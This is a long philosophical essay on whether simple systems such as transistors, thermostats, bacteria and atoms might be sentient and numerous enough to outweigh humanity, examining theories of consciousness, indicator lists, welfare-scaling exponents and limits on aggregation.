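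Processors contain many such loops. Their fast memory typically stores each bit in a cell of six transistors, four of which form two switches that feed each other. If one in a hundred of the world's 10²² transistors belongs to such a cell, there are more than 10¹⁹ of these loops, about as many as there are insects.

A larger network isn't necessarily a better candidate for sentience. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason to think this line more conscious than a line of three. Complexity isn't much help as a criterion, because nine neurons can score highly on one well-known measure of it. Adding attention to a small network takes only one more input, from a second small group of cells. Cognition doesn't settle the matter either, since a pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of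 2 and presumably feels nothing.

Herzog and colleagues assume that none of these networks is conscious, and infer that every theory leaves something out. They think recurrence and complexity are probably necessary for consciousness, but far from sufficient. Their argument is a reductio of the theories, and it doesn't identify what they leave out.

### A workspace with six parts

Global workspace theory looks more demanding. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped to develop it, observe that most processing in brains and machines is unconscious. A small part of the information becomes globally available, so people can talk about it, hold it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. According to *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, all theories in this family treat this broad accessibility as the essential feature that makes something conscious.

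A simple alarm can satisfy that short statement. It has a heat sensor, a smoke sensor and a workspace that holds one reading at a time. A display, a recorder and a fan receive only what the workspace holds. At each step the workspace takes the highest of three readings: one from each sensor and the one it already holds, which loses two points per step.

Suppose the heat sensor reads 8 and the smoke sensor reads 5.

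1. Heat wins. The display shows it, the recorder stores it and the fan starts.
2. The heat sensor drops to 0. The old reading has faded to 6, which still beats the smoke, so the alarm keeps heat "in mind".
3. The old reading has faded to 4, and smoke takes over the workspace.

For two steps the alarm detected smoke but could not report it or act on it, rather like a person shown a word too briefly to notice it. The workspace also feeds its contents into the next contest, so the alarm contains a recurrent loop.

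Hardly anyone would think the alarm feels something. It has no thoughts to combine with the heat reading, so Dehaene and Naccache's fuller description seems to exclude it. But an engineer could add a siren that sounds when the recorder shows heat followed by smoke, which seems to be a crude way of combining the two readings.

The alarm would need perhaps a thousand transistors. If it were the simplest conscious system, the world's transistors could form at most 10¹⁹ candidates, and the break-even value for each would be 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻¹². A true minimum can therefore reduce *N*, the number of candidates, without preventing them from outweighing everything else.

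### St Jules's argument and what he withdrew

St Jules (2020), in *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, used the small network argument to support the opposite conclusion. If tiny systems satisfy the best theories, perhaps tiny systems are conscious. He asked why an electron and its position shouldn't count as a neuron and its activity, and argued as follows:

1. "Global" availability only means availability throughout some system, and nothing says how large the system must be. A global workspace is therefore just a recurrent loop.
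2. Over time, a loop is a chain of events. Neuron A fires, then neuron B, then A again, and each event causes only later ones.
3. Such chains are everywhere. An electron influences other particles, which then influence the electron.
4. Some theories instead require a higher-order process, which represents or predicts another process in the same brain. But effects generally carry some information about their causes, so nearly everything predicts something else to a slight degree.

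He doubted that combining several features would help, because a pattern complicated enough to be rare in nature would also be hard to justify. He also distrusted a minimum number of neurons. Researchers could set it at the size of the smallest network that has ever reported on its own states, but somebody might later build a smaller one that did the same.

The second step is the weakest. Two neurons in a loop can keep a signal going for as long as they have energy, while a chain of separate neurons can carry it only to the end of the chain. St Jules replied that every actual loop runs a finite number of times, and that events that never happen shouldn't determine whether something is conscious. But a system's organisation includes what it would do in other circumstances, just as a bridge's strength includes its ability to carry heavier lorries than ever cross it.

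Tomasik, who is sympathetic to the conclusion, asked in a comment whether St Jules was assuming that parts must share the properties of wholes. For example, a top resting on four legs makes a table, but many people would say that a single leg is a different kind of thing. St Jules answered that he saw no good place to draw a line, though he allowed that a completely isolated electron might not be conscious.

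In October 2022 St Jules withdrew part of the argument. He now thought he had stretched some of the theories too far. Workspace theory, for example, is better understood as a description of what accompanies consciousness in human brains than as an explanation of what makes anything conscious. He also suspected that he had misread the higher-order theories. But he considered the narrow scope of these theories a weakness. This is a reasonable objection, because a theory that applies only to human brains can't be used to determine what an electron lacks.

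### Loose and strict readings

*Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If researchers define a theory's mechanism loosely, networks of fewer than ten neurons can have it. If they define it strictly, as a process found only in human brains, the theory can't be applied to octopuses or computers. Researchers can compare a picture that a person consciously sees with one that the person's brain processes unconsciously, but they have no such comparison for tiny networks, so any line between conscious and unconscious networks would be arbitrary.

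They also doubt that experiments could show loops to be necessary. A network without loops can imitate the behaviour of any network with loops as closely as anyone likes. If a surgeon replaced part of someone's visual system with a loop-free equivalent, the person would still say exactly the same things about what they saw. This makes it hard to base a minimum of organisation on loops, but it isn't evidence that a network without loops is conscious.

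Naccache (2020) answered that workspace theory can solve the small network problem. Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, defended a theory on which consciousness depends on a mechanism that checks whether sensory activity reflects the outside world. The mechanism must distinguish activity caused by the outside world from activity the brain generated itself, as in imagination. It must also separate signals from noise and pass its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions.

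This would exclude thermostats, logic gates and atoms. A thermostat can't confuse an imagined temperature with a real one, because it doesn't imagine anything. Michel and Lau accept that a computer could qualify in principle, though they suspect it might need hardware so much like a brain that it would be practically biological.

Their answer is better than a minimum number of neurons, because each requirement has a purpose. But it is mainly the requirement for general belief and rational decision that excludes simple systems. Doerig and colleagues warn that an addition made to repair a theory in this way may explain more than the original mechanism did. Which systems are excluded also depends heavily on how general their beliefs must be, since McCarthy attributed three beliefs to a thermostat.

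### What a rock computes

If Putnam is right that a rock runs every program, then it also runs the program of a mind with a workspace, imagination and general beliefs. Functionalists then couldn't use any of these requirements to rule out sentience in rocks.

A program might alternate between two states, A and B. Outside influences on a rock keep changing, so it never returns to exactly the same microscopic condition. Its conditions over four seconds are therefore all different. Putnam would call the first and third "A" and the second and fourth "B". Under this description, the rock goes through A, B, A and B, as the program requires.

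Chalmers replied in the 1990s that whether a system runs a program also depends on what it would have done in other circumstances. A machine that runs the program would go from state A to state B even if someone had started it differently. Putnam's labels cover only the four conditions that the rock actually passed through. If one grain had been slightly warmer, the rock would have been in a condition with no label.

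Chalmers saw that this wasn't enough, because a rock that contained a reliable clock and a dial could still run any program that takes no inputs. He therefore required each part of a complex program's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. A hundred parts with two possible values each have about 10³⁰ combinations, and every combination would have to lead to the next combination the program specifies. A computer can be built to do this, but we have no reason to think a rock would.

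Chalmers's condition is a good answer to Putnam, but it doesn't exclude simple systems. A thermostat has the right causal structure for a thermostat's program, because it would have switched the heater on if the room had been colder. A logic gate has the right structure for its own one-step calculation. Even two electrons would have repelled each other more strongly if they had been closer. The condition helps establish which program a system runs, but not how complex a program has to be before there is experience. Tomasik can therefore give up Putnam's theorem and still argue that electrons run a very simple program of their own.

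### Counting connections that work both ways

Integrated information theory does set a minimum. Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, explains the theory's measure, Φ (phi). Information here means how much can be inferred about a system's immediate past and future from its present state. Calculating Φ involves imagining the system divided in two, with all the connections from one part to the other cut, and working out how much of this information would be lost. The cut that loses the least information determines Φ.

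In a simplified example, two switches copy each other at every step. If the first is now on and the second off, the first must have been off and the second on one step earlier, so the present state identifies one of four possible past states. Cutting the connection in either direction destroys some of this information, so Φ is above zero. If the first switch affects the second but the second does not affect the first, a cut in the return direction destroys no information, and Φ is zero.

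A thermostat in which a sensor controls a switch has this one-way form, so the theory excludes it, at least if we don't count the room as part of the system. Including the room would add a loop, because the heater warms the room and the room affects the sensor. The theory also tends to exclude conventional computers, whatever program they run. According to Mørch, they might hold as much information as a brain, but their transistors have few connections, many of them one-way, so some cut will always do little damage.

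According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious only if its Φ is higher than that of any of its parts and any larger system that contains it. A computer as a whole fails this test, but the tiny loops in its memory might pass. A chatbot could then feel nothing while billions of memory cells in the computer running it each had some minimal experience. This worsens the problem of simple systems outweighing everything else through their numbers, because there are far more memory cells than computers.

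The theory probably implies that some physical processes have experience too. Mørch reports the view that protons and neutrons have a little Φ because their quarks form an integrated system. It is less clear whether electrons have any, since the theory applies only to systems made of separate elements and physicists regard electrons as ripples in a field. Particles in the conscious part of a brain would have no experience of their own, because they belong to a larger system with a higher Φ, but brains contain a negligible share of the world's particles.

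### Learning and staying alive

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka looked for a minimum by asking which ability marked the evolution of consciousness. They proposed unlimited associative learning, the ability to learn the value of new combinations of stimuli and actions and to build on that learning. For example, an animal might learn that a blue triangle with a lemon scent predicts sugar, even if neither the triangle nor the scent does so alone and the sugar arrives only after a delay. It could then learn that a certain sound predicts the triangle.

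Thermostats, logic gates and atoms learn nothing, so they lack this ability. The simulated mouse learns, but only about the three squares its programmer gave it. A processor running a more capable learning program might come much closer to having it.

Ginsburg and Jablonka offer this kind of learning as a sign that an animal is conscious. Its absence is weaker evidence that something is not conscious, since the elderly woman in Tomasik's example could no longer learn from reward but could presumably still suffer. The proposal therefore gives more reason to count bees as sentient than to rule out transistors.

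Another approach starts from the fact that living things have to keep themselves alive. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If feelings are an organism's way of keeping track of how well it is doing, that is a reason to connect sentience with self-maintenance. A thermostat, like Mathews's guided missile, has no self to maintain, a processor doesn't repair itself, and an atom can persist without doing anything.

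Requiring self-maintenance excludes thermostats, processors and particles, but not bacteria, which take in food, rebuild their own parts and move away from harmful chemicals. There are 10³⁰ bacteria, so someone could stop worrying about transistors and still find that bacteria outweigh humanity. Excluding bacteria takes a stricter requirement. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, lists six features that theories based on living bodies treat as important. One is interoceptive inference, or estimating the condition of one's own body, and bacteria may do nothing that counts as this.

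### Lists of indicators

Instead of choosing one requirement, researchers can draw up a list from several theories and count how many a system meets. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published such a list in 2023, with 14 indicators. Four come from workspace theory:

- several specialised systems that work in parallel
- a workspace with limited capacity, which forces the system to select
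- broadcast of the workspace's contents to all the specialised systems
- the ability to use the workspace to consult those systems one after another in order to carry out complex tasks

On a generous reading, the six-part alarm has the first three and lacks only the last. It would do badly on the rest of the list, which includes monitoring the reliability of its own perceptions. In a 2025 update, Butlin and colleagues still derive indicators from theories and use them to adjust credences. *From cacophony to hierarchy* objects that both lists depend on assumptions such as computational functionalism, the view that running the right program is enough for consciousness.

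It proposes 37 indicators, grouped into five levels that range from outward behaviour to the way a body interacts with its surroundings. A person then divides their credence among theories that disagree about which level matters. In the worked example, a thermostat meets two of the 37 on a generous reading, because it responds in proportion to what happens and has a kind of self-regulation. Its probability of consciousness is 0.000 however the credence is divided, while a human scores 1.000.

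The thermostat's result isn't independent evidence, because the researchers used the thermostat and the human to check that their model was sensible. If the thermostat had scored 0.9, they would presumably have changed the model. The result is also rounded, so a figure just below 0.0005 would appear as 0.000. For a transistor, that figure would be almost 500 million times the break-even value if a sentient transistor had as much at stake as a human.

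### ELIZA and the Digital Consciousness Model

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines 13 "stances" on consciousness. These include workspace and higher-order theories, and informal views such as the idea that something is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. The model uses 206 indicators as evidence for 20 broader features, such as attention or self-modelling, and each stance determines how much the features matter. Every system starts with a one-in-six probability of being conscious. The model adjusts this probability according to each stance and averages the results, giving more weight to the stances that a small group of experts found more plausible.

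Shiller and colleagues recognise that every stance can be satisfied in trivial ways, so they consider how common a feature is in systems that aren't conscious. If a stance strongly associates a feature with consciousness but most unconscious systems also have it, its presence multiplies the odds of consciousness by only about 1.1, while its absence multiplies them by about 0.14. If loops are that common, having one would barely raise the odds that a pair of neurons is conscious, but lacking one would greatly lower the odds for any system. This fits Herzog and colleagues' suggestion that such features are trivially necessary.

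The model was tested on ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and used fixed rules to turn them into a therapist's questions.

| System | Probability of consciousness after the evidence |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 |
| Chickens | 0.49 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 |

No stance put ELIZA above 0.03. Shiller and colleagues supplied its indicator values themselves and don't endorse the absolute probabilities, which depend heavily on the one-in-six starting point. They put more trust in the order of the systems and in the direction and strength of the evidence. For ELIZA, they report that the evidence multiplies the odds of consciousness by 0.05. (The figure of 0.006 implies about 0.03.)

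That is strong evidence by ordinary standards, but it isn't strong enough to answer an argument based on numbers. Lowering a credence from one in six to 10⁻¹² would take about eight independent bodies of evidence, each as strong as all the evidence about ELIZA combined, and nobody has anything close to that for transistors.

### Whether any minimum is arbitrary

Critics of structural requirements often ask, as Chalmers did, why experience should begin with exactly this much organisation and not slightly less.

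A sharp minimum isn't always arbitrary, though. A lump of uranium that is slightly too small can't sustain a chain reaction, because each atom that splits causes, on average, fewer than one other atom to split. Adding a gram can raise that average to one, which is enough to sustain the reaction. A theory of consciousness could justify a precise minimum in the same way if it explained what changes at that point, but none has done so yet.

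*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* deals with a similar problem about which beings matter and how much. A threshold is arbitrary if there is no good reason to put it at one level instead of a slightly lower one. It is vague if there is no fact about which side of it some cases are on. Many philosophers say that thresholds for moral status are merely vague. The paper rejects this and accepts that they are arbitrary, but argues that we can't do without them. It defends a "moderate discontinuity" view, on which crossing the threshold makes only a moderate difference to status, and large differences depend on how far beings are from the threshold.

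Applied to sentience, this would mean that a system just above the minimum matters a little more than one just below it, while a human matters far more than either. Putting the line in slightly the wrong place would then do little injustice to any single system. This is a reasonable answer for one animal or one machine, but there are so many transistors that they would outweigh humanity even if each had only a billionth of a human's weight. A small difference in how much each system matters can therefore add up to an enormous difference across the whole population.

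The view also concerns how much status to assign. If there is a fact about whether a system feels anything, choosing a gentler threshold doesn't reduce the consequences of a mistake.

### How much credence gets past

A structural requirement excludes simple systems only to the extent that we are confident in it. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that sentience requires a structure transistors lack, and gives transistors a one-in-a-million chance of sentience if that is wrong. Their credence in sentient transistors is then 10⁻⁸, which is ten thousand times the break-even value if a sentient transistor would have as much welfare at stake as a human. On the same assumptions, they would have to be 99.9999 per cent sure of a disputed theory of consciousness to bring their credence down to break-even.

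Adding requirements for sentience lowers the probability that a transistor is sentient by less than it seems to, because the requirements could all be mistaken together. Many panpsychists believe that experience doesn't depend on any special organisation. If someone gives this view a 1 per cent chance of being right, that 1 per cent remains however many requirements the transistor fails.

The Digital Consciousness Model does not include panpsychism. If we added a version of panpsychism on which ELIZA is certainly conscious and gave it 1 per cent of the weight, ELIZA's probability of being conscious would rise from 0.006 to about 0.016. Panpsychism would then contribute more to that probability than the other 13 theories combined.

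A requirement is more useful when combined with a probability cutoff. Someone who is 99.95 per cent confident that sentience requires a living body can have at most 0.05 per cent credence that transistors are sentient, which is below Sebo and Long's threshold of 0.1 per cent. They could then ignore transistors. The requirement would give them a reason for their low credence, but they would still have to defend the cutoff.

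Without a cutoff, the result depends on how much welfare a simple system would have at stake if sentience requires no minimum of organisation. At a credence of 10⁻⁸, transistors outweigh humanity if a sentient transistor would have more than a ten-thousandth of a human's welfare at stake. At the same credence, the threshold for the atoms of the observable universe is 10⁻⁶² of a human's welfare each.

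## Whether greater complexity brings enough extra welfare to prevent swamping

A defender of ordinary priorities can accept these thresholds and deny that simple systems reach them. A person can dread an operation for weeks and grieve for years, while a transistor is only on or off. If welfare capacity shrinks fast enough as systems get simpler, their numbers can't make up for it. The defender must establish how fast welfare capacity shrinks, but doesn't need a credence of zero, a probability cutoff or a structural requirement.

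### How steep the fall has to be

A power law is a simple way to describe the fall:

**w = (size of the system ÷ size of a human)ᵃ**

Size is a count of units, such as neurons or atoms, and the exponent *a* sets how steeply welfare capacity rises with size. If *a* is 0, every sentient thing has the same capacity. If *a* is 1, a system twice as large has twice the capacity, and if *a* is 2, it has four times as much.

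Suppose all the systems in a class are certainly sentient. They match humanity when their number per human, times *w*, equals 1. The exponent at which this happens is

**a = log(number per human) ÷ log(human size ÷ system size)**

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or roughly 10¹¹, and there are about 10¹² transistors per human. If a transistor counts as one neuron, the critical exponent is therefore 12 ÷ 11, or about 1.09. With an exponent of 1, the world's transistors would count for as much as 10¹¹ people, ten times humanity. With an exponent of 1.2, they would count for as much as about 600 million people.

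| Class and measure of size | Number per human | Human size ÷ system size | Critical exponent if certainly sentient | Critical exponent at a one-in-a-million credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, as one neuron each | 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| Bacteria, as one neuron each | 10²⁰ | 10¹¹ | 1.82 | 1.27 |
| Bacteria, in atoms | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁷ | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| Atoms on Earth | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁸ | 1.43 | 1.21 |
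| Atoms, observable universe | 10⁷⁰ | 10²⁸ | 2.50 | 2.29 |

Replacing the round figures with 86 billion neurons and 7 × 10²⁷ atoms in a human body changes the critical exponents by only about 0.01. Even a hundred times as many transistors would raise the critical exponent for transistors only to 1.27.

The choice of unit matters more. A neuron has thousands of connections, so it might take a thousand transistors to match one neuron. The critical exponent for transistors would then be 0.86, and an exponent of 1 would be enough to keep their total welfare below humanity's. Bacteria need a much lower exponent if we measure complexity in atoms rather than neurons, because each bacterium is then a smaller fraction of a human. A bacterium contains about 10¹¹ atoms, 10⁻¹⁷ of the number in a human, whereas one neuron is 10⁻¹¹ of the number in a brain.

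The number of atoms in an animal is a poor measure of its welfare, though. A five-tonne elephant has about 70 times as many atoms as a person, so at an exponent of 2.5 it would count for about 40,000 people. Counting only the atoms in the brain is more sensible, but it raises the critical exponent for the universe's atoms to about 2.7. An elephant's brain weighs roughly 3.5 times as much as a human's, so at that exponent one elephant would still count for about 30 people.

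### What brains reveal about the exponent

Some writers have proposed an exponent of 1 for animals. The philosopher William MacAskill, for example, suggested weighting animals' interests by their number of neurons as a very rough heuristic. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver found few explicit arguments for doing so and thought the best ones were speculative.

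One argument is that animals with more neurons matter more because they are more intelligent. But hardly anyone thinks a child's pain matters less because the child would do worse than an adult on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even dull pain, since a person can remember that it will soon be over.

Another is that extra neurons produce more intense feelings. According to a summary of Shriver's report published by Rethink Priorities, one study found that people with a thicker cortex in a particular region were more sensitive to pain, but other studies linked greater pain to smaller volumes in pain-related areas. The pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons.

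The summary does accept that an animal needs some minimum number of neurons to feel pain. Pain seems to require a representation of the body, a way of registering intensity and some connection to behaviour. A single transistor has none of these. But this supports the view that systems without the required structure have zero welfare, rather than the view that tiny systems have tiny amounts of it.

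Estimates for animals suggest that welfare falls slowly as the number of neurons falls. Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, fitted a power law to Rethink Priorities' estimates of how widely different animals' welfare can range. The fitted exponent was 0.188, and the power law explained 78.6 per cent of the variation. Grilo prefers an exponent of 0.5, but calculated results for exponents from 0 to 2. Soil ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes together had more welfare at stake than humans at exponents up to 1.24, and humans came first from 1.25.

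If the curve with an exponent of 0.188 continued down to a single unit, a transistor would have nearly a hundredth of a human's welfare, and the world's transistors would outweigh humanity by a factor of more than eight billion. That figure is unreliable because it extrapolates far below the smallest brains in the estimates, those of shrimps, which have about 86,000 neurons. Grilo wouldn't be surprised if welfare fell much faster among the simplest animals. Still, the estimates don't support the steep curve that the defence needs.

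A steep curve would also greatly reduce the weight given to animals. At an exponent of 2.7, a chicken, which has about 1/390 as many neurons as a human, would count for roughly a ten-millionth of a person. Grilo puts the number of farmed hens and broilers alive at any time at about 27 billion, and all of them together would matter as much as about 3,000 people.

### Counting the parts of a brain

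Another argument for an exponent of at least 1 compares logic gates with neurons and doesn't depend on measuring anyone's feelings. Suppose a logic gate matters a little. A neuron is at least as complicated, so it presumably matters at least as much. If neurons still matter as much when they are part of a brain, a person with 10¹¹ of them must matter at least 10¹¹ times as much as a gate.

Tomasik is sympathetic to this way of counting. On the website Reducing Suffering, he suggests valuing the parts of a system separately and then also valuing the larger system they form.

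Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine a similar argument about groups of neurons:

1. Some groups of neurons would be conscious if they operated alone.
2. If a group would be conscious alone, it is also conscious as part of a larger conscious system.
3. Brains therefore contain conscious subsystems.

The second premise is related to a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a billion people with radios imitate a brain. Block used it against functionalism, which seems to imply that the whole network has a mind. Anyone who accepts that implication must also accept that one conscious mind can be made up of others, because the people stay conscious while they use their radios.

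Even low credences in these premises can greatly increase the expected number of subjects in a brain. A human has about 400 times as many neurons as a chicken. Someone might give each premise a probability of 0.2 and assume that, if both are true, a human brain contains one subject for every chicken-sized group of neurons. The expected number of subjects is then 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17.

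There could be far more subjects the size of an insect's brain, since a human brain could contain 8.6 million groups of 10,000 neurons. If someone assigns a probability of 0.05 to both premises and to the claim that groups this small are conscious, the expected number of subjects in a human is about 1,076. If they raise all three probabilities to 0.2, the expected number is about 68,801 in a human and 177 in a chicken.

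Fischer and colleagues think these credences are much too high. Functionalists hold that a group of neurons is conscious only if it has the right relations to sensation, behaviour and other mental states, not merely because it has enough neurons. A fly's brain evolved to keep a fly alive, whereas a piece of human brain the same size evolved to do a small part of a larger job. They also argue that many theories only describe what accompanies consciousness in people. The same point led St Jules to withdraw part of his earlier argument.

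The argument from parts also favours humans less than it seems to, because theories that count small pieces of brains are likely to count small animals too. Fischer and colleagues note that the average person carries between 1.5 and 2.5 million mites, which together have about 1 per cent as many neurons as a human brain. Someone who counts each neuron also has little reason not to count each logic gate.

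Extra subjects inside people might not give us more reason to help people, either. Crummett (2022) argues in *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?* that there is a live possibility that typical adults contain subjects whose experiences matter but who aren't responsible for what the person does. Coleman's Vincent would be one. But curing someone's headache needn't make such a subject feel better. If we can't tell how an action affects these subjects, the possible benefits and harms to them may cancel out.

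The argument also assumes that parts and wholes can both count. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* describes how hard it is to add up minds that contain one another and have no sharp boundaries. Some panpsychists avoid nested minds by saying that small subjects fuse into a large one and cease to exist. As Gottlieb and Fischer describe this view, electrons that haven't fused are still subjects. A brain would then have no small subjects to add to its weight, while the electrons in a rock would still count.

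Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a person matters at least as much as the same parts would matter separately. It doesn't show that humanity matters more than a larger quantity of the same material elsewhere. Each atom could still have up to 10⁻²⁸ of a person's moral weight, so the atoms of the observable universe could count for as many as 10⁵² people, or 10⁴² times humanity.

To get a steeper curve, the defender has to explain why a whole is worth more than the sum of its parts. One way is to discount simple beings twice. Gottlieb and Fischer discuss the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that a being's moral status depends partly on its capacity for welfare. If capacity were proportional to size and status proportional to capacity, a being a thousand times smaller would have a thousandth of the welfare, and each unit of it would count for a thousandth as much. The combined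 exponent would be 2, which is enough to prevent swamping by transistors and bacteria but not by the atoms of the universe. Gottlieb and Fischer find it strange that a pig's welfare should matter less because the pig has a limited capacity for it.

An exponential curve would easily prevent atoms from swamping everything else, but it has an implication that is even harder to accept. Tomasik notes that if moral weight grew exponentially with the number of neurons, a person with 0.00001 per cent more neurons than everyone else (about 8,600 extra) would outweigh all other humans combined.

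### Being unsure of the exponent

Nobody knows the exponent, so someone who acts on expected welfare has to average an atom's welfare over the possible exponents. Suppose they are 99.9 per cent sure that the exponent is 3 and give the other 0.1 per cent to an exponent of 1. An atom has 10⁻⁸⁴ of a human's welfare if the exponent is 3 and 10⁻²⁸ if it is 1, so the average is about 10⁻³¹. The atoms of the universe then count for as much as 10⁴⁹ people, almost entirely because of the 0.1 per cent chance that the exponent is 1. Averaging the exponents instead would wrongly suggest that the atoms don't outweigh people, because the average exponent is 2.998, well above the critical value of 2.5 for atoms.

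If the curve might be completely flat, the required credence is even smaller. At an exponent of 0, each sentient atom has as much welfare at stake as a human, so atoms match humanity in expected welfare once someone's credence that both atoms are sentient and the curve is flat reaches 10⁻⁷⁰.

There are reasons to take a fairly flat curve seriously. In Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, Tomasik suggests that an organism might matter partly because it acts as a single unit, however many neurons contribute to its decision. If every organism got even a small fixed weight for this reason, the weight of very simple organisms would hardly depend on their size. Tomasik doubts that the fixed weight should be large, because then an insect and a bacterium would matter almost equally.

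Grilo applies the same reasoning to nematodes. He accepts that welfare might fall very steeply as complexity decreases, leaving nematodes with very little, but he expects some reasonable models to assign them more, and those models determine the expected total. This is the strongest reply to the defence from complexity. It works even for someone who doubts that the curve is flat, as long as their credence in a flat curve exceeds the break-even value.

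### The two envelopes

However, the reply depends on an average that can change completely with the choice of unit. A similar problem arises in the two-envelope puzzle, where one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. Someone who picks an envelope can reason that the other is equally likely to contain half as much or twice as much. On average, it would then contain 1.25 times as much as their own, so they should switch. But they could have reasoned the same way if they had picked the other envelope, so the reasoning must contain a mistake.

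In Tomasik's version, we choose whether to spare one human or two elephants from similar pain. He supposes a 50 per cent chance that an elephant matters as much as a human and a 50 per cent chance that it matters a quarter as much.

- If the human's weight is fixed at 1, the two elephants are worth either 2 or ½. The average is 1.25, so we should help the elephants.
- If the weight of the two elephants is fixed at 1, the human is worth either ½ or 2. The average is again 1.25, so we should help the human.

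The difference is enormous with atoms. Suppose someone gives a 99 per cent chance to a steep curve, on which a human matters as much as 10⁹⁰ atoms, and a 1 per cent chance to a gentler one, on which a human matters as much as 10³⁰ atoms.

| Unit held fixed | Expected weight of humanity | Expected weight of all atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One human = 1 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁸ |
| One atom = 1 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁸⁰ |

The person's opinions are the same in both rows, but the choice of unit reverses the result. Atoms outweigh humanity by a factor of 10³⁸ when the unit is a human, because the gentler curve makes atoms matter far more than expected. If the unit is an atom, the steep curve makes every human matter enormously, and humanity outweighs atoms by a factor of 10²⁰.

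Tomasik thinks we can solve the problem if we are unsure only about facts. Suppose someone has decided that pleasure is a certain kind of neural activity and knows how much of it humans have, but not how much elephants have. They can calculate the expected amount in elephants and compare it with the amount in humans. But if they are unsure how much different brains ought to matter, they are comparing different moral views, and each view's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all the values on one view by 1,000 doesn't change how that view ranks the options, but it can change which option has the highest average value across views.

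Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights*, defends using humans as the unit. People know from experience how bad a pricked finger feels, and learning that a chicken feels more or less than they had thought wouldn't change that. New information about the ratio should therefore change their estimate for the chicken. The same argument applies to atoms, which are an especially bad unit because they might feel nothing. If an atom's weight might be zero, a human might be worth infinitely many atoms, and a human's average weight measured in atoms would be useless.

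A reader objected that an alien could reason the same way. If a human and an alien each thought the other might have ten times or a tenth as much welfare, and each used their own species as the unit, each might decide to save the other's companion instead of their own. Another reader imagined someone who had lost all memory of pleasure and pain. Before feeling either again, they might pay a penny to switch from helping an alien to helping a human. Afterwards, they would use whatever they had felt as the unit and pay twopence to switch back.

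Shiller answers that the human and the alien have different evidence, because each knows only their own experience, so their disagreement isn't so strange. He grants that the result is a bit weird. The person without memories could avoid the loss by forming expectations about human and alien experience in advance and revising them consistently. The symmetry is also less troubling for atoms, since electrons don't make similar calculations about us.

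Whether the strongest reply works therefore depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. If there is a hidden fact about how much an atom suffers, Shiller's reasoning supports using humans as the unit, and even a small credence in a gentle curve brings swamping back. On Tomasik's graded view there is no such fact, and someone unsure of the exponent is unsure how much to care. The average then has no privileged unit, so the reply fails. But the two-envelopes problem arises only when someone averages over different weights, so a gradualist who settles on a fixed weight above 10⁻⁷⁰ for each atom still has to accept that atoms together outweigh humanity. Tomasik makes the same point about hydrogen.

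A gradualist who hasn't settled on a weight could score outcomes under each moral view on the same scale, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In the example with atoms, helping all humans would achieve almost everything that matters on the steep curve and almost nothing on the gentler one. It would score about 0.99, while helping all atoms would score about 0.01, so the number of atoms would hardly matter. But Tomasik points out that under this rule, someone who took egoism seriously might also have to be selfish, because it is much easier to improve one life than the lives of all animals. He prefers his parliament of moral outlooks, in which each view gets a share of his resources.

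### Refusing to add up

All these calculations add up the welfare of separate beings, but some moral views limit the sum. Fischer and colleagues mention bounded value functions, on which each additional being adds less and the total never passes a ceiling. They consider this one of the few ways for someone who cares only about total pleasure and pain to stop tiny invertebrates from dominating in the short term. But if the suffering of atoms had already brought the total close to its ceiling, torturing another person would barely change it.

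On lexical views, no number of mild pains is as bad as one case of extreme suffering. If an atom can feel only the faintest discomfort, then even 10⁸⁰ atoms can't outweigh one person being tortured. This answer appeals to people who give priority to the worst suffering, and it works whatever the exponent is, as long as an atom's worst state falls below the threshold for extreme suffering.

However, a lexical view implies that we should prevent one person's pain just above the threshold rather than slightly milder pain, just below it, in a billion people. Tomasik's treatment of dying video-game characters suggests another difficulty. He judges how extreme a character's pain is by the character's own standards, then reduces its moral weight. By that method, an atom could suffer extremely even though its suffering has hardly any weight.

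Lexical views also don't prevent swamping by small probabilities of intense suffering. A credence of 10⁻³⁰ that every atom is in agony amounts to 10⁵⁰ expected cases of agony. A lexical view that compares expected amounts would give the atoms' agony priority over all human agony, and would give both priority over all milder human suffering.

On other views, minor harms cannot outweigh a much more serious one, however many people suffer them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a worker at a television station who is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a football match that a great many people are watching. Scanlon thought we should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. Some philosophers let smaller harms add up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness.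 Many lost legs might then outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could.

Suppose a harm can count against another only if it is at least a thousandth as serious. Harms to atoms with 10⁻⁷⁰ of a human's welfare could then never outweigh a person's toothache, however many atoms there were. But the rule would also exclude insects with a millionth of a human's welfare, so people who care about insects couldn't use it against atoms without giving up most of their argument for insects.

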